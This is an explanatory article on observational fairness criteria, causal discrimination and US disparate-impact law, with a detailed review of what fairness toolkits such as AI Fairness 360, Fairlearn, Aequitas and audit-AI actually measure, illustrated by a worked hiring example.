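# Fairness toolkits and observational tests for discrimination in industry audits

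## Fairness criteria and what makes them observational

A fairness toolkit is a software package that measures whether a machine-learning model treats groups of people differently, such as men and women or Black and white loan applicants. Many also offer methods for changing the model's results. Companies and universities released many of these toolkits between about 2017 and 2020. Firms use the same kinds of measurement in company audits, where a firm tests its own system or gives an outsider access to test it.

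Nearly all of these measurements compare rates in recorded data, such as the share of each group that a model selects or the share it wrongly rejects. A gap in these rates can have many causes, and critics of the toolkits argue that the rates alone cannot show whether race or sex produced it. The dispute depends on a few definitions from statistics, causal inference and US employment law.

Suppose a company uses a model to help recruit maintenance technicians. The *sensitive attribute*, A, is the applicant's sex. The *features*, X, are the model's inputs from the application, such as years of experience, technical certificates, address and first name. The *target variable*, Y, is the outcome the model is meant to predict. Here Y = 1 means that the person would do the job well ("qualified") and Y = 0 means that they would not. The *score or decision*, R, is either the number the model outputs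 or the yes (R = 1) or no (R = 0) that the company derives from that number with a cut-off. The *joint distribution* of these variables is how often each combination of their values occurs. In practice, the company learns Y only for the people it hires, and it usually has to use a proxy such as a supervisor's rating, so a prejudiced supervisor can distort the target itself.

Leaving A out of the features does little to stop a model from using it, because other features can be *proxies*, meaning variables that carry information about the sensitive attribute. A first name, for example, is a proxy for sex. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, give the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit reveals little, but a browsing history with many such features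 lets a model guess sex quite accurately. A model that never receives A can therefore end up computing nearly the same function as one that does.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce them to essentially three, each written as a statement of statistical independence. In their notation, ⊥ means "is statistically unrelated to" and a vertical bar means "among people with the same value of".

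*Independence* requires the score to be unrelated to the sensitive attribute, written R ⊥ A. For yes/no decisions, this means equal selection rates, P(R = 1 | A = a) = P(R = 1 | A = b), so that, for example, a company accepts the same share of men as of women. Other common names are demographic parity and statistical parity. Some technical papers also call this condition "disparate impact", which can be confused with the legal doctrine of that name.

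*Separation* (R ⊥ A | Y) means that among people with the same outcome, the score is independent of the attribute. For decisions, the company must accept the same share of qualified men as of qualified women (the true positive rate), and the same share of unqualified men as of unqualified women (the false positive rate). Researchers also call this equalized odds. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

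*Sufficiency* requires Y ⊥ A | R, meaning that the outcome is independent of the attribute among people with the same score. For decisions, the share of qualified people must be the same among accepted men and accepted women, and the same among rejected men and rejected women. The condition on accepted people is often called predictive parity. For numerical scores, sufficiency is close to *calibration by group*, which requires, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group turn out to be qualified. Calibration by group implies sufficiency, and a score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated just by relabelling its values.

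Now suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. Fifty of the men and 20 of the women are qualified, perhaps because local training schemes took few women. The model accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants, regardless of sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Qualified and rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 10 | 16 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 40 | 64 |
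| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of accepted people who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

Separation holds exactly because the error rates are the same for men and women. Independence fails because the company accepts 50% of the men and 32% of the women. Sufficiency also fails because four in five of the men it hires can do the job, compared with half of the women. People could read the same table correctly and still judge the model differently. The company could defend it by its equal error rates, a rejected woman could attack it by its selection rates, and a manager who looks only at the people hired might conclude that it favored women.

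A common measure of the failure of independence is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Here it is 32/50, or 0.64. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, gives another example in *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on hiring algorithms. In that example, 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants pass a personality test scored by an algorithm, so the selection rates are 60% and 30% and the ratio is 0.5. Under the *four-fifths rule*, as worded in EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8, such as the two above, as evidence of adverse impact, and do not generally regard a higher ratio as such evidence.

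The threshold has no deeper statistical basis, and the guidance calls it "merely a rule of thumb". If five of ten men and three of ten women are selected, the ratio is 0.6, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.9, but the gap is about seven times its standard error, far too large to be chance. The federal guidance allows for both situations, since agencies may disregard a larger difference based on small numbers and may act on a smaller one that is significant in statistical and practical terms.

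Each criterion can also miss unfair treatment. A company can satisfy independence by choosing carefully among men and picking women at random at the same rate. More of the women will then fail in the job, and their poor record may count against later applicants. Separation corrects for this by comparing people with the same value of Y, but Y may be a biased supervisor's rating, which is a poor measure of merit. Some analysts compare selection rates among people who share another characteristic W, such as a technical certificate, but the result depends heavily on the choice of W. If a company excludes women by requiring a certificate the work does not need, comparing only certificate holders will hide that exclusion.

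### Why the criteria conflict

The share of qualified people in a group is its *base rate*. When base rates differ, no two of the three criteria can hold together for a yes/no outcome, apart from degenerate cases. The table contains the reason for one pair. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Out of all applicants in the group, the model accepts a fraction TPR × p who are qualified and a fraction FPR × (1 − p) who are not. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, stand for the share of accepted people who are qualified. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives

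PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p).

Separation makes TPR/FPR the same in both groups, and sufficiency makes the left-hand side, PPV/(1 − PPV), the same. Both can hold only if p/(1 − p) is also the same, which contradicts the assumption that base rates differ. In the example, TPR/FPR is 4, so selection raises the odds of being qualified from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1 among the men, and from 1 to 4 to 1 to 1 among the women. The argument assumes that the model accepts some qualified and some unqualified people. If it never accepts an unqualified person, PPV is 100% in both groups. The share of qualified people among those rejected still differs between the groups, unless the model is perfect and also accepts every qualified person.

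The conflicts in the other two pairs are easier to show. A group's selection rate equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p, where p is the group's base rate. If separation holds and the base rates differ, the selection rates can match only when TPR = FPR. The model then accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so its decisions don't help predict who is qualified. Independence and sufficiency also conflict when base rates differ, even for a perfect model. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, and each score corresponds to the same share of qualified people in both groups, then averaging over the scores gives both groups the same base rate.

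Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, credit the landmark results to Chouldechova and to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, whose work followed a public dispute over COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending. These results concern exact equality, and approximate versions are less restrictive. Benger and Ligett measure how far a model departs from separation and from sufficiency, with zero meaning that the criterion holds fully. They prove that when the features reveal the sensitive attribute, the best achievable combinations form a convex curve along which a designer trades some of one criterion for some of the other. When the features only partly reveal the attribute, full sufficiency may be unattainable, which is a further reason not to expect much from deleting A.

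Independence and separation also conflict less when the target variable has more than two values, as *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) shows under strict conditions. Suppose the company grades people as poor, adequate or excellent, and the model accepts 20%, 50% and 80% of them respectively, regardless of sex. If the men divide 40/20/40 across the grades and the women 10/80/10, the model accepts 50% of each group. Both criteria then hold, even though the two groups have different grades and the model's decisions still depend on grade. However, this balance is a coincidence, and a small change in either group's grades would upset it.

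Passing even a long list of tests is weak evidence of fairness. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) contrasts older results about criteria that cannot be satisfied together with its own result that satisfying a finite checklist of criteria "certifies nothing".

A well-trained model tends to come close to sufficiency without any effort at fairness, because the best possible prediction of Y from X satisfies sufficiency for any group that the features identify. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, and found it almost perfectly calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Such a model will generally violate separation because of the conflict described above. Good calibration by group in an audit may therefore be evidence of little more than competent training.

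In lending, the choice of criterion affects both profits and error rates. The same authors used Federal Reserve statistics on the credit scores and later payment records of 174,047 people to compare ways of setting a loan cut-off. They assumed that a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good one earns. A single cut-off for everyone earned more than cut-offs that achieve separation, and those earned more than cut-offs that achieve independence. With equal acceptance rates, the false positive rate (the rate of lending to people who then fall seriously behind) was more than three times as high for Black borrowers as for Asian borrowers.

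### What "observational" means

The calculations above required no knowledge of how the model works. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call a criterion *observational* if the joint distribution of A, X, Y and R fully determines whether it holds. When A, Y and R each take two values, eight numbers are enough to check all three criteria. For the hiring example, these are in the first four rows of the table.

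Much of the appeal of observational criteria for software developers and auditors is that they are easy to state and apply. An auditor can compute them for a secret or very complicated model, since only the model's outputs matter, and can estimate them from a sample of cases, subject to ordinary sampling error. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, add that such measures usually need no assumptions about the underlying distribution of the data. They also note that these measures guarantee fairness only for the "average" member of a group, and a subgroup or an individual may fare much worse.

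A more serious limitation is that different processes can produce the same joint distribution. The 0.64 in the hiring example could come from a model that marks women down for being women, or from one that ignores sex and responds to certificates that women had less chance to earn. Both are cause for concern, but the company's own decision rule discriminates directly only in the first case, and the remedies differ. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues developed this concern into a formal argument about when observational criteria fail.

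### Causes, interventions and mediators

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows show which variables an analyst assumes influence which others. A simple graph for the hiring case has three arrows. One runs from sex to certificate, because training schemes admitted fewer women. Another runs from certificate to decision, because the model scores applicants with certificates higher. The third runs directly from sex to decision and represents the possibility that the model responds to sex itself. The certificate is a *mediator*, a variable that lies on a path from the sensitive attribute to the decision and transmits part of the attribute's influence.

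The arrows in a causal graph represent claims about what would happen if someone changed a variable. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, whereas observation selects the cases that already have that value. Suppose the company notices that certificate holders perform better. Paying for all applicants to take the certificate might not improve performance, because the current holders may just have more experience. Experience would then be a *confounder*, a common cause of certification and performance. In standard notation, P(Y = 1 | C = 1) is the share of good performers among people who hold certificate C, and P(Y = 1 | do(C = 1)) is the share of good performers there would be if everyone received it. An analyst can compute the first from the joint distribution, but obtaining the second requires an experiment or the kind of assumptions a causal graph expresses.

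*Causal discrimination* is a difference in decisions that the sensitive attribute produces, either directly or along a path that one judges unacceptable. The direct effect is the easy case, because one can change only the sex on an application and see whether the decision changes. The graph does not show whether the path through the certificate is acceptable, so one has to judge that separately. If technicians need the certificate to work safely, many people would accept its influence on hiring, whatever they think of the training schemes. If the job does not require it, or if the company ran the training scheme and turned women away, the same path is discriminatory.

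### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law makes a related distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination, in which an employer treats someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. One formulation is that a similarly placed person outside the protected group would have been treated better, and *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) interprets this as a concern with the direct path from attribute to decision. *Disparate impact* arises when a facially neutral practice disproportionately excludes one group and the needs of the job don't adequately justify it. In the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The lower courts found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled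 against the company because the requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no significant relation to job performance. In the terms of the hiring example, the diploma was a mediator, and the Court did not accept it as a justification for the disparity.

A disparate-impact case has up to three steps. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer may then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the worker may reply that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step, and it may not be enough even there, because the worker must trace the disparity to a specific practice. "Cause" here refers to the practice producing a gap between groups, whereas in disparate treatment it refers to the protected characteristic producing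 the decision.

The US government is now challenging the second doctrine. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that disparate impact should cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It therefore called the EEOC guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, effective January 2027.

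## What the toolkits' code and documentation measured

Fairness toolkits apply the criteria described above to a table of recorded cases. Their makers published the code and most of the formulas, so anyone can check which columns of the table a measurement uses. The result can depend only on those columns. The software is therefore good evidence of what an audit could find with it, but not of how firms used it.

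### Makers and intended users

The first programs of this kind came out of academic research. Julius Adebayo wrote FairML for a master's thesis at MIT. It scores how strongly each input influences a model's predictions. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates FairML's code repository to January 2016. FairTest, which Florian Tramèr and colleagues presented in 2017, searches for associations between a system's predictions and protected attributes. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2022), a review of open-source auditing tools, describes FairTest's purpose as finding unwanted associations and unfair or offensive treatment of users.

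The University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy released Aequitas in May 2018. The paper *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a toolkit for data scientists, who would compare models while building them, and for policymakers, who would check a system before accepting it and at intervals afterwards. A policymaker who doesn't program can upload a table to a website and get a report. The paper's examples come from criminal justice, public health and policing. Companies had less use for the toolkit at first because its license did not allow commercial use.

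The repository of pymetrics' *audit-AI* (2018) dates from the same month. pymetrics, a start-up that screens job candidates for employers, built the library around US employment guidelines. InfoQ's *Pymetrics Open-Sources Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) reported the release that July.

IBM introduced AI Fairness 360 in September 2018, according to Computerworld. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, intended the toolkit for researchers comparing methods and developers working in industry, and they added a web demonstration for business staff. They counted more than 71 metrics in the first version, whereas TOP500's *IBM Introduces Software to Alleviate AI Bias* reported 30. Such counts are a poor measure of variety, because the library offers many metrics both as a difference and as a ratio, and some functions duplicate others under different names. The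 first version also had nine algorithms for reducing the gaps that the metrics measure. IBM moved the project to LF AI, an open-source foundation, in July 2020, according to LF AI's *AI Fairness 360*.

Google released the What-If Tool, a visual interface for probing a model without writing code, in the same month as IBM's toolkit. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues describe in *The What-If Tool* (2019) how they first hoped to reach journalists, activists and civil society groups. They narrowed the audience to people with some experience of machine learning after trials showed that users need a trained model and a dataset to start with. Google's Fairness Indicators, released in December 2019, computes selection and error rates for each group at several cut-offs and is meant for much larger datasets.

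Microsoft's Fairlearn started as the code for a research paper on one algorithm for making yes/no models fairer. Some of the paper's authors tried to bring it into industry and found that practitioners seldom had that exact problem and more often needed to assess a model. Microsoft's white paper *Fairlearn* (May 2020) therefore presents an assessment dashboard alongside the algorithms, and names data scientists and developers as the users. LinkedIn's Fairness Toolkit followed in August 2020, and Amazon added SageMaker Clarify to its commercial cloud service that December.

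### Selection rates and tests of chance

The commonest functions compare selection rates. For the recruitment example, with R = 1 for an accepted applicant, they are

difference = P(R = 1 | women) − P(R = 1 | men)

ratio = P(R = 1 | women) / P(R = 1 | men).

IBM's toolkit, AIF360, calls the first *statistical parity difference* and the second *disparate impact*. For the hiring table, they are −0.18 and 0.64. The user has to declare which group is "privileged", and disparate impact uses that group's rate as the denominator. If the user swaps the groups by mistake, disparate impact becomes 1.56, which a careless reader might take for a pass because it exceeds 0.8.

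The two functions also accept a dataset with no model decisions. AIF360's source code then calculates their results from the base rates of the recorded outcomes. In the hiring example, 20% of the women and 50% of the men are qualified, so the functions return −0.30 and 0.40. "Disparate impact" in a report can therefore refer to a model's decisions or to a gap in the data that existed before the model was trained.

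Fairlearn does not require a privileged group. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the project's user guide, defines the demographic parity difference as the highest selection rate among the groups minus the lowest, and the ratio as the lowest divided by the highest, so the ratio never exceeds 1. With many groups, chance alone widens the gap between the highest and lowest rates, especially if some groups are small. SageMaker Clarify has the same pair of measures, which AWS calls the difference in positive proportions in predicted labels and disparate impact. The mean difference in themis-ml, a smaller library by Niels Bantilan from 2018, is also a difference between groups' selection rates.

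audit-AI tests independence and nothing else. The documentation of pymetrics' *audit-AI* defines a *bias ratio*, the pass rate of the lowest-passing group divided by that of the highest-passing one, and compares it with the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The library then tests whether the gap could be due to chance, with p < 0.05 as the usual standard in hiring:

- Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if one shuffled the passes and fails among the applicants at random.
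- The chi-squared test approximates the same calculation for larger samples and can take several groups at once, while the z-test divides the gap between two rates by its standard error.
- A Bayes factor compares how well equal and unequal pass rates fit the data.
- Analysis of variance compares the groups' average scores, for models that output a number.
- The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test compares groups within each region or time period and pools the results.

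In pymetrics' illustration, 1,000 people from each of four ethnic groups take a test, and 250 Asian, 270 Black, 240 Hispanic and 260 white candidates pass. The bias ratio is 24/27, or 0.889, and the chi-squared statistic is 2.6 (p ≈ 0.45), so the model passes both checks. With ten times as many candidates and the same pass rates, the p-value would be about 0.000008, and the model would fail the chi-squared test but still pass the four-fifths rule. In the recruitment example, the gap of 18 percentage points is 2.6 times its standard error (p ≈ 0.01), so the company fails both checks.

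A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not distinguish direct discrimination from a response to certificates. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test can also rule out that a gap arises only because women applied more often in regions where the company hires few people. However, it controls only for the variable by which the analyst divides the data.

pymetrics describes the four-fifths rule as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Raghavan and Kim (2026) dispute this. They point out that the rule does not define discrimination in law, and that courts have generally rejected it as a decisive test even for the first step of a disparate-impact case. They also consider it a crude statistic that flags some harmless practices and misses some that deserve scrutiny. Fisher's test and the chi-squared test belong to the same family in their classification, because both compare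 only the rates of positive outcomes. The company nevertheless relied on the ratio for its own products: it told clients that it screened models by their minimum bias ratio before deployment, a claim that Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, later examined.

In the sample call in audit-AI's documentation, the user supplies only a column of genders, a column of model scores and a name for the category, and the program prints a line reporting that gender passes five tests. The argument for the gender column is named "labels", which in most machine-learning software would mean the true outcomes. The call does not take true outcomes, so it cannot compute an error rate.

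### Error rates and the tolerance band

Measures of separation need the recorded outcome Y as well. AIF360's *average odds difference* combines the two error-rate gaps:

½ [(FPR for women − FPR for men) + (TPR for women − TPR for men)].

According to AIF360's documentation, an average odds difference of 0 indicates equality of odds. However, unequal odds can also give 0, because the measure averages the gaps between groups in true positive and false positive rates, and these gaps can cancel. Suppose a model accepts 80% of qualified men and 70% of qualified women, and 20% of unqualified men and 30% of unqualified women. It is less accurate for women in both cases, yet its average odds difference is 0. A second function averages the absolute gaps, which cannot cancel, and returns 0.10. Fairlearn's *equalized odds difference* takes the larger absolute gap by default. If the true positive rates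 differ by 0.2 and the false positive rates are equal, AIF360's absolute version gives 0.1 and Fairlearn's function gives 0.2, so an auditor who quotes a limit should also name the formula.

The *false-positive-rate ratio* divides one group's false positive rate by another's. Aequitas builds its whole report from ratios of this form. The user picks an attribute and a reference group, and the program divides each group's rate by the reference group's rate. Saleiro and colleagues then accept a result that falls within a tolerance band,

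τ ≤ disparity ≤ 1/τ,

where the user chooses τ (tau). Their example is τ = 0.8, borrowed from the four-fifths rule, which gives a band from 0.8 to 1.25.

The choice of reference group can determine whether a group passes. The suggested reference groups are the largest group, the group with the lowest value, or a historically favored group. If three groups have false positive rates of 10%, 12% and 14%, the ratios to the middle group are 0.83 and 1.17, and all three groups fall within the band taken from the four-fifths rule. Relative to the lowest group, the ratios are 1.2 and 1.4, and the third group fails. The result can also depend on whether the test compares errors or successes. If a company accepts 95% of qualified men and 90% of qualified women, the women-to-men ratio of true positive rates is 0.95, which is well within the band, but the ratio of false negative rates (10% to 5%) is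 2. The four-fifths rule concerns selection rates in employment and provides no support for applying the same band to error rates.

Testers of an early version of Saleiro and colleagues' toolkit complained that they could not tell which of the many metrics mattered for their problem. Saleiro and colleagues responded with a "fairness tree", a flowchart that starts from the decision to be made. For actions that may hurt people, such as an inspection that can end in a fine, it directs the user to false positives, and for actions that help people, it directs the user to those the model missed. According to RBC Borealis, the AI laboratory of a Canadian bank, IBM's toolkit offers no comparable help with exploring definitions of fairness, so its users must already know which one they want.

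One Aequitas case study, however, shows that a model may contribute little to the disparity an audit measures. A US city wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to reoffend within six months, out of about 400,000. Since the help was a benefit, the audit compared *false omission rates*, the share of people left off the list who did reoffend. The rate was 5.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people, a ratio of 1.6. About 4.4% of everyone in the data reoffended, or some 17,600 people, and the model correctly picked about 110 of them, too few to change either group's rate much. The 1.6 is therefore almost entirely the ratio of the two groups' recorded reoffending rates, and nearly any list of 150 people would have produced a similar ratio. Saleiro and colleagues reported that the city's existing method was more biased by this measure, although a list that short leaves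 little room for a difference.

The What-If Tool searches for cut-offs that meet a chosen definition of fairness. Its users can ask for a single cut-off, separate cut-offs for each group, demographic parity, equal opportunity or equal accuracy. By default, the tool assumes a cut-off of 0.5 and gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, which would be a poor assumption for a lender that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one. In the demonstration by Wexler and colleagues, with census data and a model that predicts high income, demographic parity required a higher cut-off for men and a lower one for women. Their table of definitions describes equal opportunity as similar shares of correct predictions among people whom the model predicts to be positive. That is predictive parity, a part of sufficiency, whereas the research they cite for the term requires equal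 true positive rates.

The table below sorts the toolkits' named metrics by criterion, using the standard definition of equal opportunity. Many of the metrics under separation and sufficiency test only half of their criterion, such as false positives but not false negatives.

| Toolkit | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | Statistical parity difference; disparate impact | Average odds difference; equal opportunity difference; false-positive-rate and false-negative-rate ratios | False-discovery-rate and false-omission-rate ratios | Overall error-rate ratio; consistency; generalized entropy index |
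| Fairlearn (2020) | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | | Worst-case accuracy; worst-case squared error and log loss |
| Aequitas | Predicted prevalence disparity | False-positive-rate and false-negative-rate disparities | False-discovery-rate and false-omission-rate disparities | Predicted positive rate disparity |
| What-If Tool | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | | Equal accuracy; single-case edits; nearest counterfactual |
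| Fairness Indicators | Positive rate | False positive and false negative rates | False discovery and false omission rates | |
| audit-AI | Bias ratio; Fisher, chi-squared and z-tests; Bayes factor; analysis of variance | | | |
| FairTest | Association between prediction and attribute | | | Search for regions with high error |
| themis-ml | Mean difference | | | |
| FairML | | | | Influence of each input |

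In the table, the *false discovery rate* is the share of accepted people who are unqualified, or 1 minus the PPV. Aequitas's *predicted positive rate* is each group's share of all the people selected. Saleiro and colleagues call equality of these shares "statistical parity", a name that other toolkits use for equal selection rates. If 300 men and 100 women apply and the company accepts half of each, the selection rates are equal, but men make up 75% of those selected and the ratio of women's share to men's is one third. An audit could therefore report that these decisions meet or fail statistical parity, depending on which toolkit's definition it uses.

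### One call, step by step

Suppose the recruitment company audits its model with AI Fairness 360 (AIF360). It loads a table with one row per applicant and columns for sex and the recorded outcome, which is a supervisor's rating of 1 (qualified) or 0. It makes a copy of the table in which the model's decisions replace the ratings, then defines men as the privileged group and women as the unprivileged one. AIF360's classification metrics take only the two tables and the group definitions, with the ratings as true labels and the model's decisions as predictions.

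When the company asks for the false-positive-rate ratio, the program calculates the share of people with a rating of 0 whom the model accepted. This is 16 of 80 women and 10 of 50 men, a rate of 0.2 for each group. The program divides the women's rate by the men's and returns 1.0, which means the rates are equal. On the same data, the disparate-impact ratio is 0.64. The false-discovery-rate ratio is 2.5, because half of the accepted women are unqualified, compared with a fifth of the accepted men.

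None of these calculations uses the applicants' experience, certificates or addresses. The company could replace those columns with random numbers after the model has made its decisions, and all three results would stay the same. The call also doesn't run the model, so it can't show what the model would have decided about a different applicant. It treats the supervisors' ratings as correct, however biased they are.

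Missing outcomes can distort the result even more. If the company loads data only for the people it hired, because only they have ratings, every decision in the table is an acceptance. The false positive rate is then 100% for both sexes, and the ratio of the two rates is 1.0 regardless of the model.

IBM's own tutorial starts earlier, with the data used to train a model. In *AI Fairness*, Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020) load US census records, declare white people the privileged group, and compare the shares of people with an income above $50,000. The result is −0.104553, meaning the share is about 10.5 percentage points lower for people who are not white. They call this bias in the training data and apply an algorithm that edits features and labels, after which the same function returns −0.051074. They conclude that the step was "very effective". Neither figure estimates how much race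 affected anyone's pay. The first does not separate the effects of discrimination by employers from those of age, schooling, hours or place, and the second is the same gap recalculated on the edited records. The edited data may well lead to a model with more equal selection rates, which was the aim.

The parity difference is simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet. In a University of Edinburgh exercise, students use Excel to calculate it for the first 700 rows of a German credit dataset, with applicants divided at age 25. They should get −0.118448637, the same figure that the toolkit prints.

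### Consistency, edited cases and influence scores

A few functions do something other than compare group rates. AI Fairness 360's *consistency* measures whether similar people receive similar results. For each person i, the program finds the k people with the most similar features (five by default) and compares that person's result with their average. In its later documentation, AIF360 gives the formula

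consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σ |Rᵢ − average R of the k nearest neighbors of i|,

where n is the number of people. If an accepted applicant has four accepted neighbors and one rejected one, the gap is |1 − 0.8| = 0.2. A result of 1 means that everybody got the same answer as their neighbors. An earlier edition of the documentation printed the formula without averaging over the neighbors. Read literally, it would give a company that accepts every applicant a score of 0.2 when the answer should be 1, so it looks like a slip in the text, and it is a reason to check the code before relying on a printed definition.

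The formula for consistency does not refer to sex or race. A company that accepts all men and rejects all women can score a perfect 1 if each applicant's nearest neighbors are of the same sex, for instance because men and women trained at different schools and live in different areas. A company that tosses a coin for each applicant would score about 0.5, although sex has no effect on its decisions. The score also depends on which features count towards similarity. If one of them is a biased supervisor's rating, a rejected woman would look similar to weak male candidates.

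Another function, the *generalized entropy index*, measures how unequally benefits fall across individuals. It assigns a benefit of 1 to a correctly classified person, 2 to a wrongly accepted person and 0 to a wrongly rejected person. In the recruitment example, the selection ratio is 0.64, but women have a higher average benefit than men (1.12 compared with 1.00) because the model wrongly accepts more of them.

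The What-If Tool comes closer to a causal question because it lets a user change a value in one person's record and run the model again. In one demonstration, Wexler and colleagues raised a person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000, and the model's score for high income rose from 0.336 to 0.991. They suggest using the same method to ask whether a woman would have got a loan "if she were male instead of female". The tool can also vary a feature over its whole range and plot the average prediction.

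This is a real intervention that no table of past decisions could replace, but it changes only an input to the model. It shows whether the model's output changes when the recorded sex changes and the rest of the record stays fixed. In the causal graph for the hiring example, it tests the direct arrow from sex to decision and leaves out the path through the certificate. If a company has deleted the sex column, the user has no recorded sex to edit, even if the model has learned to infer sex from first names and addresses. The user could edit those too, but would then have to decide what else would have been different if the applicant had been a man, such as the certificate, the years of experience, or perhaps the decision to apply. The user can't determine this from the data alone, and the tool leaves the choice to them.

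Despite its name, the tool's *nearest counterfactual* is a different operation, which takes a person the model rejected and finds the most similar person in the dataset whom it accepted. For a numerical feature, the distance between two people is the absolute difference divided by the feature's standard deviation. For a categorical feature, it is zero if the two people match, and otherwise the probability that two people drawn from the data would share a value. By default, the tool adds these distances. If the data has equal numbers of men and women, a difference in sex therefore counts as much as a difference of half a standard deviation in experience.

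In the census demonstration, the selected person had $3,411 in capital gains, while the nearest counterfactual had none, was slightly younger and worked longer hours. The model had learned to associate small gains with low income, so lower gains could help a person get a positive prediction, and the edit described above showed that much higher gains could too. The comparison is hard to interpret causally because the two people differ in several ways at once. Wexler and colleagues acknowledge that they use "counterfactual" differently from Judea Pearl, who developed much of modern causal inference. Pearl uses the word to mean what would have happened to the same person if one fact had been different.

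FairML changes a model's inputs across many cases and ranks the inputs by their influence on the predictions. An analyst could obtain these scores without access to the model's internals. A high score for race would be a warning, but a low score is weaker evidence because race may influence the predictions through proxies. The score for a postcode does not show whether the model uses it to infer race or to estimate commuting time. As with single edits, this measures the effect of an input on a model. It does not estimate the effect of a person's race on their life, including their schooling, their credit history and the final decision.

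In this group, themis-ml comes closest to having causal code. Bellamy and colleagues list among its methods an "additive counterfactually fair estimator", which predicts each feature from the sensitive attribute and trains the model on the residuals. This treats the attribute as a cause of the features and assumes that nothing else confounds the relation. But the estimator is a method for building a model, and themis-ml's metric for testing one is still a gap in rates. The toolkit is unrelated to Themis, a 2017 program that automatically generates test cases to look for discrimination. IBM Research's launch announcement, *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, lists them as separate projects.

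Neither IBM nor Microsoft claimed to have solved this part of the problem. Both mentioned *counterfactual fairness*, which holds when a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. Bellamy and colleagues said later releases might add it to the explanations, and Microsoft wrote in 2020 that Fairlearn did not yet support it.

### The makers' warnings about scope

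Mahoney and colleagues at IBM advise using the company's toolkit "in only a very limited setting", namely allocation or risk-assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes, where one wants a statistical notion of sameness. Lending and hiring can meet this description, but a chatbot that insults some of its users does not, nor does a system for which nobody has recorded the users' race. Even within this setting, they regard the results as the start of a discussion among the people concerned.

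They also tie the choice of metric to an assumption about the data. They recommend selection-rate metrics, such as disparate impact, to users who believe that groups have equal ability and that recorded differences come from biased measurement, and average odds difference to users who believe that the records reflect ability. Their example is the SAT, a US college admissions test, whose scores may reflect students' ability or may partly reflect the structure of the test and of society. The advice is sensible, but it requires users to settle part of the causal question before choosing a function, and the output won't show them if their assumption was wrong.

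Other statements from the same project are less careful. LF AI introduces the software as a way to "examine, report, and mitigate discrimination and bias", and Mahoney and colleagues define discrimination as a systematic advantage for privileged groups. By that definition a gap in outcomes is itself discrimination, so the toolkit can detect it, but it can't detect causal discrimination as defined earlier. A manager who reads LF AI's description but not the warnings could easily mistake a passing score for a finding that the company does not discriminate.

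pymetrics cautions that identifying bias in training data and models is "not sufficient to solve the problem of discrimination", though it calls doing so a step in the right direction. Microsoft goes further and denies that any software can fully remove bias from a system or guarantee fairness. Its toolkit covers two kinds of harm to groups: withholding opportunities or resources, and working less well for some people than for others. It does not address stereotyping or insults directly, and it leaves aside justice and due process.

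Microsoft's white paper also defines unfairness by the harm to people and not by its cause, because prejudice in society, thin data about one group and poor design often occur together and reinforce one another. Fairlearn's user guide leaves intent out of the definition too, and avoids the word "bias" when describing what the software does. There is a good case for this, since a speech recognizer that fails for people with a certain accent needs repair whether or not anyone meant to exclude them, and an error rate is enough to show the failure. The approach is less satisfactory in the hiring example, because the company needs to know whether to change its model, drop the certificate requirement or open its training scheme to more women, and the selection ratio would be 0.64 in every case.

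## Which toolkits practitioners used

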